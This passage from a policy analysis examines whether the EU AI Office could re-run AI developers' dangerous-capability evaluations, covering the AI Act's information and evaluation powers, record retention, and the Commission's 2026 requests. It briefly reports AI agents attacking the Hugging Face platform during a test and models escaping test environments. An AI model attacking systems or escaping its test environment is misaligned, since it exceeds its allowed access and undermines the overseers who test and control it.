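The AI Office can request the "detailed description" that signatories keep under Measure 10.1. This description covers the results and strategies of all their evaluations under the chapter.

The AI Act itself contains a similar duty. Under Section 2 of Annex XI, the technical documentation for models with systemic risk must include a detailed description of the evaluation strategies and results, with the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying limitations. Where applicable, developers must also describe their adversarial testing and any adaptations of the model, such as fine-tuning. These requirements apply to developers whether or not they have signed the Code.

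Whether a description is enough to repeat a test depends on the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science defines an evaluation protocol as the full set of procedures in an evaluation, including which items it contains, how testers format the prompts and query the model, and how they score the outputs. The Network recommends that testers who improve a protocol over several rounds record what they changed each time, why, and how it affected the results. A competent engineer could probably rebuild a multiple-choice test from a description that detailed and a copy of the questions.

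An agent test is harder to rebuild. The engineer would have to recreate the servers, their security flaws and the model's tools, and small differences could make the tasks easier or harder. This would be closer to a new test than a re-run, so a different score would be hard to interpret.

### Information requests under Article 91

*Article 91* gives the European Commission a formal power to request more information from developers of general-purpose models. According to Mondaq, this can include documentation and any additional information needed to show compliance with Articles 53 and 55. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of possible fines.

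The AI Office could argue that "information" includes evaluation code, because staff may need the code to find out whether a test worked. But Article 55 of the Act doesn't use the word "reproducible", so the Office would have to link its request to the article's requirement for standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. A developer might answer that a detailed description is enough, and offer to explain the code in a meeting.

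Article 91 also lets the AI Office request information only from the developer. If an independent external evaluator ran the test, the developer may not have the questions, the code or the outputs, so the AI Office may need the evaluator's cooperation to check the result.

### Evaluations by the Commission under Article 92

Under Article 92, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation after consulting the AI Board. It can do so on either of two grounds:

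- to assess whether the developer complies with the Act, if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient;
- to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel.

If staff wanted to re-run a developer's test to check the score, they would probably rely on the compliance ground, so they would first have to request information and find it insufficient. A new test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack would fit the second ground more easily.

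The Commission can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. Recital 164, in the text given by artificialintelligenceact.eu, provides for independent experts to carry out evaluations on the AI Office's behalf, so the Office could hire a team that already has a suitable cyber test instead of building one.

API access alone might not be enough to repeat an evaluation. If the developer tested a helpful-only version and AI Office staff received the public version, they would mostly measure its refusals. The Code's glossary generally counts versions with few or no safeguards as part of the "model". It is less clear whether the Office can obtain a version that was never on the market when it requests access to the "model concerned" under Article 92. The Office would have a good argument that it can, because the purpose of its evaluation is to investigate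 the risk.

MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reports that draft procedural rules would let the Commission inspect source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. With that access, Commission staff could run and fine-tune the model themselves if they had the hardware and skills. But the draft powers that MLex lists do not specifically include access to the developer's evaluation software.

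### Would the materials still exist?

The Code's ten-year retention rule follows the list of detailed descriptions in Measure 10.1, and its wording does not clearly extend to anything else.

| Material | Duty to keep it under the Code |
|---|---|
| Detailed description of the evaluations and their results | At least ten years after the model's release |
| Records of key decisions and the reasons for choosing a method | Signatories must keep track of them, but the Code states no period |
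| Information about serious incidents | At least five years, under Measure 9.4 |
| Evaluation code, tasks and test environments | No express duty |
| Complete outputs and logs | No express duty, unless they contain relevant information about a serious incident |
| Old model versions | No duty |

A signatory could therefore keep a good description of a test for a decade after losing the means to run it. Commitment 6 allows for the deletion of old models, since it requires signatories to protect a model's parameters (also called weights) until they publish or "securely" delete them. Deletion can improve security, because nobody can steal a deleted model, but it makes an exact re-run impossible.

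The problem can arise long before a developer retires a model. Developers often test several checkpoints before release and keep training in between. If a signatory tested a checkpoint in March and released a later one in May, the AI Office would need the March checkpoint to repeat the test. Developers can also change tools and safety filters after release without changing the model.

The Code addresses this problem for serious incidents. Recital (j) says that relevant information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a signatory learns of one, and therefore calls for records in advance. The same can happen to evaluation logs, but the Code has no equivalent recital for them. The two rules can overlap when a test causes an incident. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked the Hugging Face platform during a test, and logs of such an event would probably fall under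 the five-year rule.

It isn't clear whether an evaluation still counts as "reproducible" after the signatory has deleted the model. Appendix 3.1 governs how signatories conduct evaluations, so a signatory could say it met the duty when it ran the evaluation. The AI Office could reply that a result that becomes impossible to check within weeks of release was never reproducible in any useful sense. The AI Office could avoid much of this argument by requesting the code and logs for the most important tests as soon as it receives the Model Report.

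### Practical obstacles

Even if the materials exist, the AI Office may not be able to use them. Suppose a government laboratory tests a model with classified questions about nuclear weapons. The developer may never have seen the questions, or may not be allowed to pass them on. The AI Office could run a proxy test with unclassified questions, but the scores might differ only because the questions are different.

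Biological test questions are less likely to be classified, but sharing them increases the risk that they end up in models' training data, so the International Network recommends keeping questions or answers private. The AI Office's own questions carry the same risk, because a developer may be able to record them if staff send them through its API. The Code bans developers from storing independent external evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission, but the ban doesn't mention the AI Office. Staff would need the developer to agree to similar limits, or a way to run the model where the developer couldn't see the questions.

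Developers also build scaffolding that works only on their own systems, so the AI Office could be unable to run it even with all the code. A practical solution would be for the developer to rerun the test on its own computers while AI Office staff watched, chose the tasks and checked the settings. Staff might need the developer's consent for such a visit, because the power to inspect premises that Mondaq describes under Article 75a relates to certain AI systems, not to the models those systems are built on.

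Automated tests can be fairly cheap to repeat. The fictional cyber test allows 2.5 million tokens for each of 400 attempts, so a full re-run would use at most 1 billion tokens. At an assumed price of EUR 10 per million tokens, it would cost up to EUR 10,000, or EUR 40,000 with the higher limit of 10 million tokens per attempt. Engineers' time would probably cost more than the computing. The International Network recommends balancing statistical power against the budget when choosing the number of items and attempts, but it leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice.

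Human studies are harder to repeat. To repeat the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, staff would need eight weeks and new participants, because the original ones have now practised the tasks. For a study like this, the realistic check is to obtain the anonymised data and repeat the analysis.

### How often do safety results hold up?

There is little public evidence on whether the AI Office could repeat an evaluation. No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have re-run a signatory's dangerous-capability test with the original materials and reported how closely the scores matched, although a small study could easily have gone unnoticed.

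The nearest figures are for ordinary benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues found that different organisations' scores for the same model disagreed in about half of cases. But the study compared results that organisations had published for their own purposes, often with different or unknown settings. It therefore shows how often scores disagree when testers don't share their setup, not how often a careful re-run would fail.

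By contrast, repeated runs under fixed conditions can agree closely, as they did in the study of small coding agents, where the researchers could repeat the same setup at will. The AI Office could do this only if it received the code, the settings and the exact model version.

### What the Commission has done so far

In May 2026 the Commission was still negotiating access to the most advanced models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but the Commission hadn't decided which EU body would use it. Talks with Anthropic about Mythos were less advanced after four or five meetings, and a Commission spokesperson would not say whether it had formally requested access. The UK's AISI had already tested Mythos directly.

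The Commission depended on such offers until its enforcement powers began in August. Anthropic had by then also offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*. In the same article, the Commission's Henna Virkkunen said that information requests and, where necessary, model access would "become mandatory" from August.

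The Commission sent its first formal requests in late August. Reports disagree about the date and the recipients:

- Mondaq gives the date as 29 August.
- Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August.
- Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, cites a Commission spokesman who said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests.
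- Virkkunen said that only some developers had received the safety questions.

The best available statement from the Commission is Virkkunen's interview in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August. She said the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week, which rules out 29 August as the starting date. Mätzler's date of 24 August is probably right, because it was the Monday of that week and he represents AI developers in their dealings with the Office.

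According to the interview, the Commission sent copyright questions to more than 30 companies and safety questions to a smaller group that included developers of the most advanced models. This is consistent with Virkkunen's statement, reported by TVN24, that about ten developers received safety requests. She said the Commission left some developers out because it was already in close dialogue with them. The Commission has not published the recipients' names.

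The safety questions covered how developers protect their models from theft, what access they give external evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the Commission requested evaluation code, test data or old model versions. But the full requests are not public and may contain more detail.

Mätzler says the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Euractiv explains that if a company doesn't respond, the Commission can send a further request and then impose a fine.

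In September the Commission said it was working on its own secure test environments so that it could examine the most advanced models itself. It was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about this, according to the German trade publication etailment, which cites the news site Heise. The Commission did not say which model versions it would test. Its staff could keep their test questions private much more easily if the models ran inside these environments rather than on the developers' servers.

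The Commission will need skilled staff as well as computing power. Pisonero Hernández reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, and only some of them are likely to have the skills to run a complex agent test. A report by the policy group Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare, found the Office's projected staffing and budget inadequate for enforcement and recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Outside experts can make up for part of the shortage, and Mätzler notes that the Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

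In November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reports that the Office asked how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had answered the August requests and staff were still analysing the replies. She said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

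She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. The AI Office could learn about that behaviour through an information request only if the company has kept the logs and can search them. Otherwise, it would have to look for the behaviour in its own tests.
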